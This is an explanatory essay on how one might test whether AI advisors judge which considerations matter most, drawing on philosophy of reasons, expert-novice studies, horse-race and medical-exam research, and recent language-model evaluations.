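# Measuring whether AI advisors can judge which considerations matter most

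## What it means to weigh considerations, and what a test could check answers against

Weighing considerations means judging how much each should count for or against an option and drawing a conclusion from all of them together. A *consideration* is any fact, argument or value that counts for or against the option, and its *weight* is how much it should count, or how much it does count in somebody's reasoning. Philosophers more often call considerations "reasons". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* opens with the case of Sarah, who has promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. If she is only a little tired, the promise outweighs the benefit of resting.

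Anyone who gives advice has to judge which considerations matter most, and some people do it much better than others. Psychologists, medical examiners and intelligence agencies tried to measure this difference long before chatbots existed. AI researchers have now taken up the problem because large language models (the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) advise anyone who asks, on anything from cars to legislation.

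A long, orderly memo is some evidence of thought when a human adviser has spent days writing it, but weaker evidence when a model produces it in seconds. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,000 machine-written reviews of machine-learning papers with human reviews. GPT-5's reviews averaged about 1,450 words and the human reviews about 530, yet the models often missed specific weaknesses that the human reviewers had noted. Models also sometimes find the right point but do little with it. For Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a research note whose author calls its conclusions very tentative, several chatbots advised an imaginary legislative aide on which of a dozen health bills to push. A couple of them mentioned the importance of a pandemic-preparedness bill, but only in passing. The view that the bill deserved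 more attention is one author's opinion, which makes it hard to test answers against.

People who read such advice often can't correct it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted about 53% of the wrong ones, compared with about 58% when an explanation argued for the answer and about 47% when they saw arguments both for and against it. With 25 people in each group, these differences are weak evidence, but another experiment points the same way. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37% of questions right alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing its explanation, yet their confidence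 still rose. Both experiments used questions with a known right answer, and someone reading a policy memo has less to check the advice against.

### Four abilities that can come apart

An advisor who weighs well finds the considerations, ranks them, gives them weights, and reaches a conclusion that follows from the weights. An advisor can do any of these steps well and the next one badly. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) similarly separates naming candidate products from choosing among them, and lists 19 ways an answer can go wrong between the customer's request and the final pick. A model that names a product people recommend does not necessarily choose it.

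*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems) and found that about three in five define what they measure as a composite of several abilities. It recommends scoring those abilities separately. A single score for a composite doesn't show which ability was lacking. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions on medical cases, partly separates them, with one scale from 0 to 3 for the completeness and relevance of the data used and another for identifying and prioritizing clinical problems. But on the second scale, a report can get a 2 for either a limited omission or weak prioritization, so the score doesn't show whether the AI failed to find something or failed to rank it.

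In an invented example, a city council is deciding whether to make its buses free. Five considerations bear on the choice, and the council will adopt the plan if their weights add up to more than zero.

| Consideration | Weight | Total without it | Recommendation without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents without cars can reach more jobs | +4 | −3 | Reject |
| Cleaner air | +2 | −1 | Reject |
| Visitors find the city easier to use | +1 | 0 | Tie |
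| Crowding at peak hours | −1 | +2 | Adopt |
| Lost fares | −5 | +6 | Adopt |

The total is +1, so the council adopts the plan. Suppose two advisors each list all five considerations. One leads with the lost fares and the access to jobs. The other leads with visitors and crowding, then discusses the air, and mentions the lost fares only in a closing line. Both score five out of five on *coverage*, the share of relevant considerations that an answer mentions, although the second advisor has the order of importance exactly backwards.

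Ranking the considerations correctly is not enough either. An advisor may do that and still put the lost fares at −7, which brings the total to −1 and reverses the advice. An advisor may also get every weight right and then wrongly conclude that the council should drop the plan, on the grounds that lost fares are the biggest single item.

### What "matters most" can mean

Which of the five matters most? The obvious answer is the lost fares, which have the largest weight. But strike them out and the council still adopts the plan, with a wider margin. Strike out access to jobs, or cleaner air, and the recommendation reverses. A consideration whose removal would change the recommendation is *pivotal*, and cleaner air is pivotal with less than half the weight of the lost fares. (Without the visitors the total is zero, and whether that changes the recommendation depends on how the council settles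 ties.)

Whether a consideration is pivotal depends on what else is on the list. If nobody had thought of access to jobs, the total would be −3 and the council would reject the plan. The lost fares would then be pivotal, because without them the total would be +2. Missing one consideration can therefore change whether another is pivotal, even if the advisor found and weighed that other one correctly.

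People also say that a question "matters most" when they mean that it most deserves investigation. If the council knows from its accounts exactly what fares bring in, the lost fares still count just as much against the plan, but there is nothing left to learn about them. The council can only guess at the effect on the air, and a trial might show that there is none, in which case the plan would fall short. It would therefore do better to spend its research money on studying the air. This is the idea behind the *value of information*, the amount by which learning an answer can be expected to change a forecast or improve a decision.

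Some fields have their own definitions of what makes a consideration important. An intelligence analyst choosing between rival explanations looks for evidence with high *diagnosticity*, meaning evidence that fits one explanation much better than the others. A fact that every explanation predicts equally well doesn't help the analyst choose, however alarming it is. Someone judging objections to an argument looks at *centrality*, meaning how important the point under attack is to the whole position, because a correct objection to an aside leaves the position intact.

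A tester has to pick one of these senses before scoring anybody, because "the lost fares" is the right answer if the test asks which consideration is heaviest but a wrong answer if it asks which is pivotal.

The bus example uses arithmetic for convenience, and philosophers would object to taking it literally. *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) discusses the view of Trudy Govier, a theorist of argument, that "outweighing" is a metaphor and that we cannot literally measure the reasons on each side and subtract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers also universally reject the idea that reasons always add up. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Similarly, if shooting a man would cause him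 severe pain, the fact that it would cause him pain is not an additional reason against it. One repair is to add only basic reasons that do not overlap, holding the background circumstances fixed. The bus example assumes this, so an advisor who listed "less exhaust" beside "cleaner air" would be counting one benefit twice.

The idea of a pivotal consideration holds up fairly well against Govier's objection because it doesn't require putting a number on anything. To find out whether cleaner air is pivotal, we only need to ask what the council should do if the air stayed the same.

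### Reliability, validity and two coefficients

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent scoring gives the same result. *Validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, two people who carefully count the words in a memo will agree, but the count is a very poor measure of judgment. Agreement among expert raters doesn't guarantee validity either. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *JUDGMENTBENCH* that raters of legal work can converge on surface features that are only loosely connected with quality. Bean and colleagues found that only 53% of the AI benchmark articles they reviewed offered evidence for the benchmark's validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

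When the answer is a ranking, testers often use a *rank correlation*, a number from −1 to +1 that measures how closely two rankings match. The usual version is Spearman's, which for *n* items without ties is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give +1 and opposite ones give −1, so the advisor who had the bus considerations backwards would score −1 despite getting full marks for coverage. Swapping two neighboring items lowers a perfect score by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, although in most decisions a mistake at the top does more damage. With five items, for example, swapping the first and second gives 0.9, and so does swapping the fourth and fifth.

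The *intraclass correlation coefficient* is a common measure of reliability for numerical scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define it in general terms as the variance of interest divided by the total variance, where variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. When several raters score a batch of memos, the scores differ partly because some memos are better than others, which is the variance of interest, and partly because raters are erratic. If real differences contribute a variance of 4 and erratic scoring contributes 1, the coefficient is 4/5, or 0.8. Researchers often regard values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent, while a value below 0.5 means that noise contributes more of the variance than real differences do.

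The coefficient depends on the memos as well as on the raters. If the same raters score a batch of nearly equal memos, with a real variance of 0.5, it drops to 0.33 even though the raters are just as careful as before. It also depends on which version is used. If one rater always gives two points less than another, the gap lowers the version for absolute agreement but doesn't affect the version for consistency. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both when raters differ systematically.

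### What a test can check answers against

Whichever statistic a test uses, it compares an advisor's answer with a *reference standard*. In arithmetic the standard is the right answer, but for the weight of a consideration there are several candidates, none of them very satisfactory.

A test can check answers against expert opinion even when nobody can look up the truth. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) do this in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* to score how well models judge arguments about philosophy and the risks of AI. But competent people disagree, partly because their judgments are noisy. From the disagreement among their own raters, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with the best possible judgment would score about 85 out of 100 on that test. People can also disagree because a question leaves priorities open. Hallak and colleagues point out that when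 a customer asks for a "large and cheap" car without saying which matters more, online commenters may favour the roomier car and the model the cheaper one without either being mistaken. A low agreement score could therefore reflect either a reasonable difference in priorities or bad advice.

Testers can instead create the differences in quality themselves. They might have a model write an excellent, a good and a middling answer to the same request, then check whether a scoring method ranks them in the intended order. The tester knows that order without consulting a judge, as they must when the judging method is itself being tested. But answers made to differ in quality tend to differ in other ways too. In Yang and colleagues' legal experiment, the better answers were also longer, so a judge who merely liked long answers would have done well.

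A tester who chooses the weights in advance has an exact answer key. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models on the choices of 100 imaginary characters. Each character chose between things of one kind, using random weights on five attributes. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a condo and might care about ceiling height and floor space. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. When the researchers later asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, the replies correlated at about 0.5 with the weights implied by the models' own choices, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is a respectable result about self-knowledge, but because the weights were random, the method can't test whether a model weighs attributes as it should. If Macbeth was randomly assigned a preference for low ceilings, a model could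 report that preference correctly without showing that anyone ought to choose a condo that way.

A test could also check answers against what later happens. Later events don't depend on any rater's opinion, so they are the natural standard for forecasts. They are a less clear standard for advice, because an outcome has many causes. The bus council, for example, could weigh everything correctly and still see its plan fail in a recession. Yang and colleagues considered asking lawyers which of two briefs the winning side had filed, but decided against it because strong briefs lose when the facts or the judge are against them.

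The remaining candidate is internal consistency, which needs no answer key. The tester looks for answers that cannot all be right. Cooper and colleagues check, among other things, that a model never rates two claims as more likely to be true together than one of them alone. Hallak and colleagues showed models the same two cars in both orders and found that one small model, Llama-8B, picked whichever car came first both times in about a quarter of the comparisons. The tester doesn't need to know which car is better to see that something other than the cars decided those choices. Passing such a check proves much less than failing it, since an advisor who always treated peak-hour crowding as decisive would also be consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) examines 6,433 pairs of arguments for which a small AI judge picked the same winner in both orders. The judge agreed with human readers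 on about 82% of these pairs and consistently picked the argument people had not preferred on the rest.

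## Experts and novices on a policy problem: the Soviet agriculture study

When nobody knows the right answer to a question, researchers can still compare how experts and novices answer it. James Voss, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues did this with a policy problem in 1983. They asked people to imagine that they headed the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to raise crop productivity, which had been low for several years.

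*The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) reports that four groups took part: political scientists who specialized in the Soviet Union, political scientists who studied other places, such as Latin America, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy. Everyone thought aloud while working, and the researchers coded the transcripts at two levels. The first recorded what speakers were doing with the problem, such as stating a constraint, splitting off a smaller problem or proposing a solution. The second recorded how they argued, for example by citing a fact, giving a reason or drawing a conclusion. If someone said "build more grain stores, because the harvest rots by the roadside" (an invented example), the first half would count as a solution and the second as a reason for it.

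| Group | Time spent representing the problem | Solutions | Chains of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet specialists | Much | Few, abstract | Long |
| Other political scientists | Much | Few, abstract | Short |
| Chemists | Little | Many, more concrete | Short |
| Undergraduates | Little | Many, more concrete | Short |

Representing a problem means working out, before trying to solve it, what causes it, what limits the minister's options, and which difficulties belong together. Both groups of political scientists did this at length, whether or not they knew much about Soviet farming, but only the specialists backed their solutions with long chains of argument. A professor's habit of talking at length can't explain this difference, because the chemists were also professors and didn't produce such chains.

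*Explorations in graphical argumentation* (van Bruggen, 2003) explains that the novices typically isolated separate causes and proposed to remove each one. Suppose a student blames old tractors, bad seed and poor roads, and offers a remedy for each. A specialist might reply that all three persist because farms gain nothing by growing more, and begin with what the state pays for grain. The specialist has weighed the causes to some extent by finding one that accounts for the others. A test of coverage would probably still score the student higher, because the student gives three causes and three remedies while the specialist gives one of each.

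It is less clear that the specialist's answer is better advice. "Few and abstract" may describe a deep diagnosis or a vague one, and a minister can't do much with "improve incentives". Voss and his colleagues also couldn't wait to see which plans worked. Van Bruggen reports that they called this difficulty *delayed evaluation*. A solution may take years to show results, so the person proposing it can only argue that it ought to work. The study's reference standard was therefore group membership, which showed how specialists argue but not whether their plans would have produced more wheat.

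Another experiment casts doubt on counting solutions at all. The psychologist Jan Maarten Schraagen asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a store brand. In Schunn and Anderson's account, specialists in sensory psychology and psychology professors from other fields both produced *more* solutions than students did. Experts in the Soviet study produced fewer. The professors from other fields also worked about as systematically as the specialists, yet their designs, though perfectly logical, were unlikely to work for practical reasons. That is an uncomfortable result for anyone who wants to judge advice by how well it is organized. (The specialists' designs got their higher marks from other specialists, so a shared taste may explain some of the gap.)

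Some skill seems to carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Schraagen (1990) reports in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise* that experts who lacked knowledge of the particular subject still divided a problem into parts and solved them in a definite order. He also notes that in Voss's research such experts named more general subproblems than novices did. The chemists apparently lacked this skill, but Schunn and Anderson suggest that they may have had it and known too little about politics to use it.

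### Sorting physics problems

Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser studied problem representation more directly in 1981. They asked eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates to group 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without solving them. According to Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, the study established that novices sort problems by surface features, such as whether they involve a pendulum or an incline, while experts sort them by "deep structure", such as whether the solution uses conservation of energy or Newton's second law.

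For example, one problem might be to find the speed of a block at the bottom of a frictionless ramp after it slides from rest and drops 20 centimeters. Another might be to find the speed of a pendulum bob at the bottom of its swing after it is released from the same height. These problems look different but have the same solution. The energy lost in falling, *mgh*, becomes energy of motion, ½*mv*², so *v* = √(2*gh*), or about 2 meters per second. A third problem, finding how hard somebody must push to hold the block still on the ramp, looks like the first but is solved by balancing forces.

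Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts relied mostly on deep structure when judging whether two problems had similar solutions, but that surface resemblance still clearly hurt their performance. Skill at sorting problems is also only indirect evidence of skill at solving them. Mason and Singh, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, which covers three classes of more than a hundred students each, describe it as one of several "proxy predictors".

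A tester could give advisors a similar task, using past decisions instead of physics problems, and ask which ones resemble the free-bus plan. One advisor might pick every decision about transport. Another might pick free museum entry and free school meals, because in each case a public body gave up revenue to get more people to use a service. The second grouping looks deeper, but city government has no agreed theory, as physics does, that settles which cases belong together, so the tester would need an argument for marking the first advisor down.

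### How much information experts use

In *How much information does an expert use?* (1992), James Shanteau, a psychologist at Kansas State University, argued that experts often use no more information than novices, and sometimes less. In his view, experts stand out because they can tell which information is relevant.

In one study behind the argument, Richard Ettenson, Shanteau and Jack Krogstad (1987) asked professional auditors and accounting students whether a proposed accounting adjustment was large enough to matter. They then estimated statistically how much each item of information affected the answers. Both groups used about the same number of items, so counting them would not have shown how the groups differed. The professionals relied mainly on the adjustment's effect on net income, while no single item dominated the students' judgments.

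Experience doesn't guarantee this kind of selectivity. Gaeth and Shanteau (1984), in *Reducing the influence of irrelevant information on experienced decision makers*, tested 12 experienced student judges of soil samples and found that irrelevant information swayed them. A lecture about which details to ignore barely helped. Interactive training then reduced the influence of the irrelevant information and made the judgments more accurate, though extra practice may account for part of the improvement because the training came after the lecture. When the researchers retested five of the judges more than a year later, the benefit appeared to have lasted.

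The best-known experiment on the subject used horse races. Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute, described it in a talk to financial researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (1973). The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter written for intelligence analysts, describes the design. Eight experienced handicappers, who predict races for betting, saw a list of 88 facts normally available about a horse, such as the weight it would carry and its jockey's record. Each chose the 5 facts he would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40 he would most want. He then predicted the first five finishers in each of 40 real but disguised races four times, using 5 facts, then 10, 20 and 40.

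The online chapter *Additional information* reports that the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time with five facts, compared with 10% for a random choice among ten horses. They expected to be right 19% of the time. With 40 facts, they were still right 17% of the time, but their confidence had risen to more than 30%. *Study of Horse Handicappers*, by the blogger Big Al (2020), reproduces passages from the talk in which Slovic says that the handicappers often changed their rankings when they judged a race a second time, and changed them more when they had more information.

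With eight people and 40 races, the experiment produced only 320 predictions at each level of information, of which about 54 (17%) picked the winner, so it could easily have missed a gain of two or three percentage points. Slovic also told his audience that three handicappers got worse with more facts, two improved and three stayed about the same, but with only 40 races each, that split could well be luck. Each man also saw the same race several times, with more facts each time, and might have grown more confident simply from going over it again.

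Other experiments had similar results. According to the CIA chapter, 32 psychologists read a man's case history in four installments and answered 25 questions about his personality after each. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy hardly improved. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, report three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy, and suggest that people don't allow for the limits on how much information they can use. In an experiment described in *Additional information*, people predicted basketball results less accurately when they saw the teams' names as well as their statistics. More information does sometimes improve a judgment, according to the CIA chapter, and contradictory information can lower confidence.

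Slovic's finding that accuracy stayed flat is usually cited as evidence of overconfidence, but it also bears on how well the handicappers selected facts. Each handicapper had picked his own first five. If he picked well, there may have been little for the other 35 to add, and his mistake was to let them raise his confidence. We can't tell how well he picked, because nobody also gave him five facts drawn at random and compared the results.

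### What a test of an advisor could score

That missing comparison would make a good test. An advisor could choose five facts from a long list and forecast from those alone, then from five facts chosen at random, and then from the full list. If the forecasts from its own five match later events much better than those from the random five, and nearly as well as those from the full list, the advisor has shown *selectivity*. A short answer is much weaker evidence, because an advisor may mention only five things because it thought of only five.

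*Problem representation* is harder to score from an essay, since anyone can open with a paragraph on root causes. Chi's experiment suggests using pairs of cases. For example, two cities might both have buses that run half empty, one because residents can't afford the fare and the other because the routes don't go where people work. Free fares might fill the buses in the first city but do little in the second. If the tester gives both cases the same complaints and leaves the cause to be worked out from the details, an advisor that reacts only to the complaints will recommend the same policy for both cities.

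A longer chain of argument has more places to go wrong. If a conclusion depends on five steps, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten steps it is about 35%. So length alone is a bad measure of *depth of support*. A tester could instead remove one step and ask the advisor what happens to the conclusion. An advisor that understands its own argument should say that the conclusion loses its support if the step was essential, but still holds if a separate argument also supports it.

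It would also be a mistake to award points for spelling out every step. Voss later analyzed experts' transcripts using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, in which a fact supports a claim through a general rule called a *warrant*. In *Toulmin's Model and the Solving of Ill-Structured Problems* (2005), he reports that the experts provided substantial backing for their arguments but essentially never stated the warrants. A scorer who required warrants would have marked the experts down for leaving out what they considered obvious.

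To test *resistance to irrelevant detail*, the tester adds a fact that shouldn't matter and checks whether the recommendation changes. Slovic's handicappers changed their minds even when they saw the same race twice, so the tester also has to ask the original question again. If an advisor changes its recommendation in 12% of cases after an irrelevant addition and in 8% when asked the same question again, the addition accounts for about four percentage points. The test also needs some relevant additions, because otherwise an advisor that ignored everything new would get a perfect score.

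### Whether the experts were right

All this assumes that the experts are worth imitating. The small samples give some reason for caution. Schunn and Anderson's own comparison of psychologists with students, which used a more typical scientific task, included only four specialists in memory and six psychologists from other fields. But even a larger sample wouldn't show that the experts gave good advice. An astrologer, for example, can reason consistently, even eloquently, without predicting anything correctly. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against defining expertise by a style of reasoning.

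Political experts have a poor record at forecasting. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, outperformed the experts. The experts were hardly more accurate inside their specialties than outside them, although they clearly beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing.

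Those comparisons roughly match the groups in the Soviet study. Political scientists of both kinds spent a long time on the problem and proposed few solutions, while students did neither, and Tetlock's professionals were more accurate than his students. The specialists differed from the other political scientists in building long chains of argument, but Tetlock found almost no difference in accuracy between specialists and other professionals. The people and tasks differed between the studies, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it makes depth of support look like the least trustworthy of the four signs.

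Tetlock's account of style supports the same conclusion. He called experts who explained events through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many smaller ones "foxes", terms he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs were the worse forecasters, particularly at long range in their own fields. A test that rewarded a few solutions and long supporting arguments might favor hedgehogs. But forecasting is only part of giving advice. A specialist who can't predict the next harvest may still know why a proposed reform failed twice before.

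Expert judgment is better in some fields than in others. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, uses the nature of the task to reconcile research that portrays experts as biased with research that portrays them as highly skilled. Larrick and Feiler add that experience provides accurate feedback only when the task is predictable. A physicist soon finds out that a solution is wrong, but an adviser on Soviet farming might wait ten years and still be unable to separate the effect of the advice from that of the weather. Copying a physicist's way of sorting problems is therefore safer than copying a political scientist's way of arguing about policy.

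### Whether the signs mean the same in a language model

The Soviet specialists could produce long arguments because they had spent years learning about the country. A language model trained on a great deal of expert writing can produce the form of such an argument on request, for nearly any position. A user can also tell it to start with root causes and recommend only two measures. A tester who finds these features in its answer therefore learns less than Voss did when he found them in unprompted speech. The machine-written paper reviews described earlier also showed that a long text can lack substance.

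Imitating the form of good advice is less likely to be enough when a test changes the details of a case and checks how the recommendation changes. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, added remarks to school arithmetic problems that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points, depending on the model. *Medical Large Language Models are Easily Distracted* (2025), by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, added distractions, including references to unrelated health conditions, to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Accuracy fell by up to 17.9%, and additional medical training did not remove the problem. Both experiments used models that are now well out of date,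 so their methods are more useful today than their results.

Even here, a model that subtracts the small kiwis may have misunderstood the arithmetic, or it may have assumed that the question's author mentioned them for a reason. People usually mention things because they think they matter, and exam questions rarely include unnecessary numbers. A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by asking the model whether a kiwi's size affects the count.

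Policy questions are also difficult because people disagree about what is irrelevant. The color of the buses clearly shouldn't affect whether they are free, but most competent advisors will ignore it, so it makes an easy test. The mayor's election next year is a more tempting distraction, but some advisors would call it irrelevant and others would say it decides whether the plan survives long enough to work.

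## Medical examinations that stopped rewarding thoroughness

People who design medical exams face a milder form of this problem. Doctors also have to decide which of many facts matter, but later tests often show what was wrong with the patient, and exam designers have decades of candidates' scores to learn from. Even so, for years some of the main exams meant to assess judgment mostly rewarded thoroughness.

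One popular format was the *patient management problem*, a simulation on paper. The candidate read a short description of a patient, then chose from long printed lists of questions to ask, examinations to perform and tests to order. Each choice revealed a result. Experts decided in advance which choices were helpful, and candidates earned points for making them. The format was much cheaper than watching every candidate with real patients, and it looked more like medical practice than multiple-choice questions did.

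Experienced doctors often scored no better than trainees on these examinations, and sometimes worse. Suppose a problem offers 50 choices, of which 20 are helpful and the rest are harmless but pointless (the numbers are invented). A nervous trainee makes all 50. An experienced doctor recognizes the disease, makes six of the helpful choices and stops. On *proficiency*, the share of the helpful choices that a candidate makes, the trainee scores 100% and the doctor 30%. Examiners could also calculate *efficiency*, the share of a candidate's choices that are helpful, which gives the doctor 100% and the trainee 40%. But if they average the two, the trainee still scores higher, with 70% to the doctor's 65%.

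A less flattering explanation is that some experienced doctors had become careless or out of date. A proficiency score doesn't show whether a doctor skipped a question because the answer wouldn't change anything or forgot to ask it.

One remedy was to make candidates state their conclusions without a printed list to prompt them. In *A Criterion-Referenced Approach to Measuring Medical Problem Solving*, Wolf, Allen and colleagues (1985) tried this with 175 medical students and 15 problems. Their new index included an open-ended *differential diagnosis*, a list of the diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms. The index was better than the usual proficiency score at separating students who had mastered the material from those who had not.

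The problems were also too long. According to *How to write short cases for assessing problem solving skills*, long simulations rested on two assumptions that turned out to be wrong. One was that problem solving is a general skill that carries over from case to case, and the other was that different experts solve the same problem in the same way. If the skill doesn't carry over, someone who handles chest pain well may handle a rash badly, so a candidate's score on a few long cases depends heavily on which cases come up.

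A standard formula gives the combined reliability of *k* similar cases as *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one case. If *r* is 0.09, for example, 12 cases have a combined reliability of 0.54 and 40 cases have 0.80. An examiner with half a day therefore gets a more reliable result from many short cases than from a few long ones.

### Checklists and overall impressions

The same question about thoroughness came up in practical examinations. In an *objective structured clinical examination*, candidates move between rooms, called stations, and see an actor playing a patient in each. An examiner may tick off items on a checklist, such as "asks about sleep", or give a *global rating* of how well the candidate handled the patient overall.

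*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared checklists with global ratings. Fourteen medical students on clinical placements, 14 family-medicine residents (doctors still in specialist training) and 14 practicing family doctors each conducted two 15-minute interviews. The family doctors scored significantly higher than the other two groups on the global ratings, but significantly lower on the checklists.

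The natural explanation is that the family doctors skipped questions whose answers they could guess or didn't need, but the participants' diagnoses don't clearly support it. Each participant gave one diagnosis after two minutes and another at the end, and the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy either time, although an experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate difference. The examiners may also have rewarded a confident manner, since anyone watching an interview can tell a 25-year-old student from a doctor with 20 years in practice.

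Later evidence has been more favorable to checklists. In a 27-station examination of internal-medicine residents, only one station had ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. But those residents were all in their first four years of training, while the 1999 reversal appeared among doctors who had finished theirs. Checklists may track trainees' progress well and then stop working for experts, who know what to leave out. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, by Homer, Fuller and colleagues, describes a move in checklist design from simple yes-or-no items toward larger ones that can carry different weights.

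### Key features

In 1984, at a conference on medical education in Cambridge, a group of educators proposed a different kind of written question, which Georges Bordage and Gordon Page later developed. They gave marks only for the few steps critical to resolving a case, which they called its *key features*. These are typically steps where candidates are likely to make mistakes. The Medical Council of Canada later adopted the format for its national licensing examination.

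In this invented exam item, a 29-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with pain low on the right side of her abdomen that began that morning. She feels faint when she stands up, and her last period was seven weeks ago. For the first question, candidates write down the one condition the doctor most urgently needs to rule out. For the second, they choose no more than two tests from a list of 25.

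The answer to the first question is an ectopic pregnancy, which implants outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. The answers to the second are a pregnancy test and a pelvic ultrasound. A doctor might also have sensible reasons for ordering a urine culture or a liver panel, but each would use one of the two allowed choices. Under a strict rule, a candidate who chooses three tests gets no marks for the question, even if both correct tests are among them. The trainee who made all 50 choices in the patient management problem would therefore score zero here.

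A key feature is like a pivotal consideration, but it is something to do or recognize rather than a reason for or against an option. A similar question about the free buses might let an advisor name only two things the council should find out before it votes. Adapting the format would be easy, but it would be hard to justify the answer key. Gynecologists can defend the pregnancy test by pointing to patients who died without one, while a committee choosing the two key facts about buses would have little besides its own opinion to support its choice.

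Short cases help with reliability, but it is still hard to achieve. *Adapting the key features examination for a clinical clerkship* (Rose Hatala and Geoffrey Norman, 2002) reported a reliability of 0.49 for a two-hour examination with 15 problems. By the formula above, reaching 0.79 would take about 60 such problems and eight hours. The evidence on validity is more encouraging. Three decades of research mostly support using the scores to measure clinical decision-making, though Bordage and Page did much of that research themselves.

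The format tests whether candidates can pick out what is decisive but not whether they give it the right weight, which limits its use for judging advice. A candidate who orders the pregnancy test gets full marks even if they would misinterpret a negative result.

### How far should a new fact move you?

The *script concordance test* tries to measure directly how much weight a candidate gives a new fact. The candidate reads a short case, a hypothesis or plan, and a new fact, then rates how far the fact shifts the hypothesis or plan on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 means no effect. For example, the case might be a 60-year-old man with chest pain, the hypothesis a heart attack, and the new fact that the pain spreads to his left arm. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes the skill as interpreting data in ambiguous or uncertain situations, which other tests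 do not measure adequately.

A panel of experienced doctors takes the test first, and their answers determine the scoring in place of an official answer. An answer's score is the number of panel members who gave it divided by the number who gave the most popular answer. If 6 of 10 panel members choose +1 for the pain in the arm, 3 choose +2 and 1 chooses 0, then an answer of +1 scores one point, +2 scores half a point and 0 scores a sixth of a point.

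| Answer | Panel members | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| +1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

If we mark the panel by its own key, the average member gets (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.17)/10, or about 0.77, on this item. A typical expert would therefore score about 77% on a test made up of such items. A candidate who scores 68% is much closer to the experts than that score would suggest if it were the percentage of right answers.

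Some evidence supports the script concordance test. Roberti, Roberti and colleagues (2016), in *Script concordance test in medical schools in Brazil*, found that students in the pre-clinical years averaged 51.6% and students in the clinical years averaged 63.4%. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review covering Germany, Austria and Switzerland, cites earlier work in which scores predicted how well candidates later reasoned in oral examinations.

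Critics object that the scoring gives credit for contradictory answers. Suppose five panel members think a fact makes a heart attack more likely (+1), four think the fact makes it less likely (−1) and one thinks it makes no difference. A candidate who answers +1 gets a full mark, and one who answers −1 gets 0.8. The fact can't do both, so at least one of these answers is wrong, but the scoring rewards them almost equally. Matthew Lineberry, Clarence Kreiter and Bordage himself made this objection in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (2013).

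Defenders reply that competent doctors do disagree about uncertain cases, and that a test with one right answer would hide this. Test designers can drop items on which the panel splits in opposite directions, which deals with the worst cases, but the score still depends on who sits on the panel. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* shows this with a 30-item test taken by 985 students. The same answers earned a median score of 69.1 when 20 residents set the key, 67.1 when 20 less experienced physicians did, and 65.4 when 20 experienced physicians did. The differences are small, and it is at least reassuring that imitating one's peers would work least well against the experienced panel's key.

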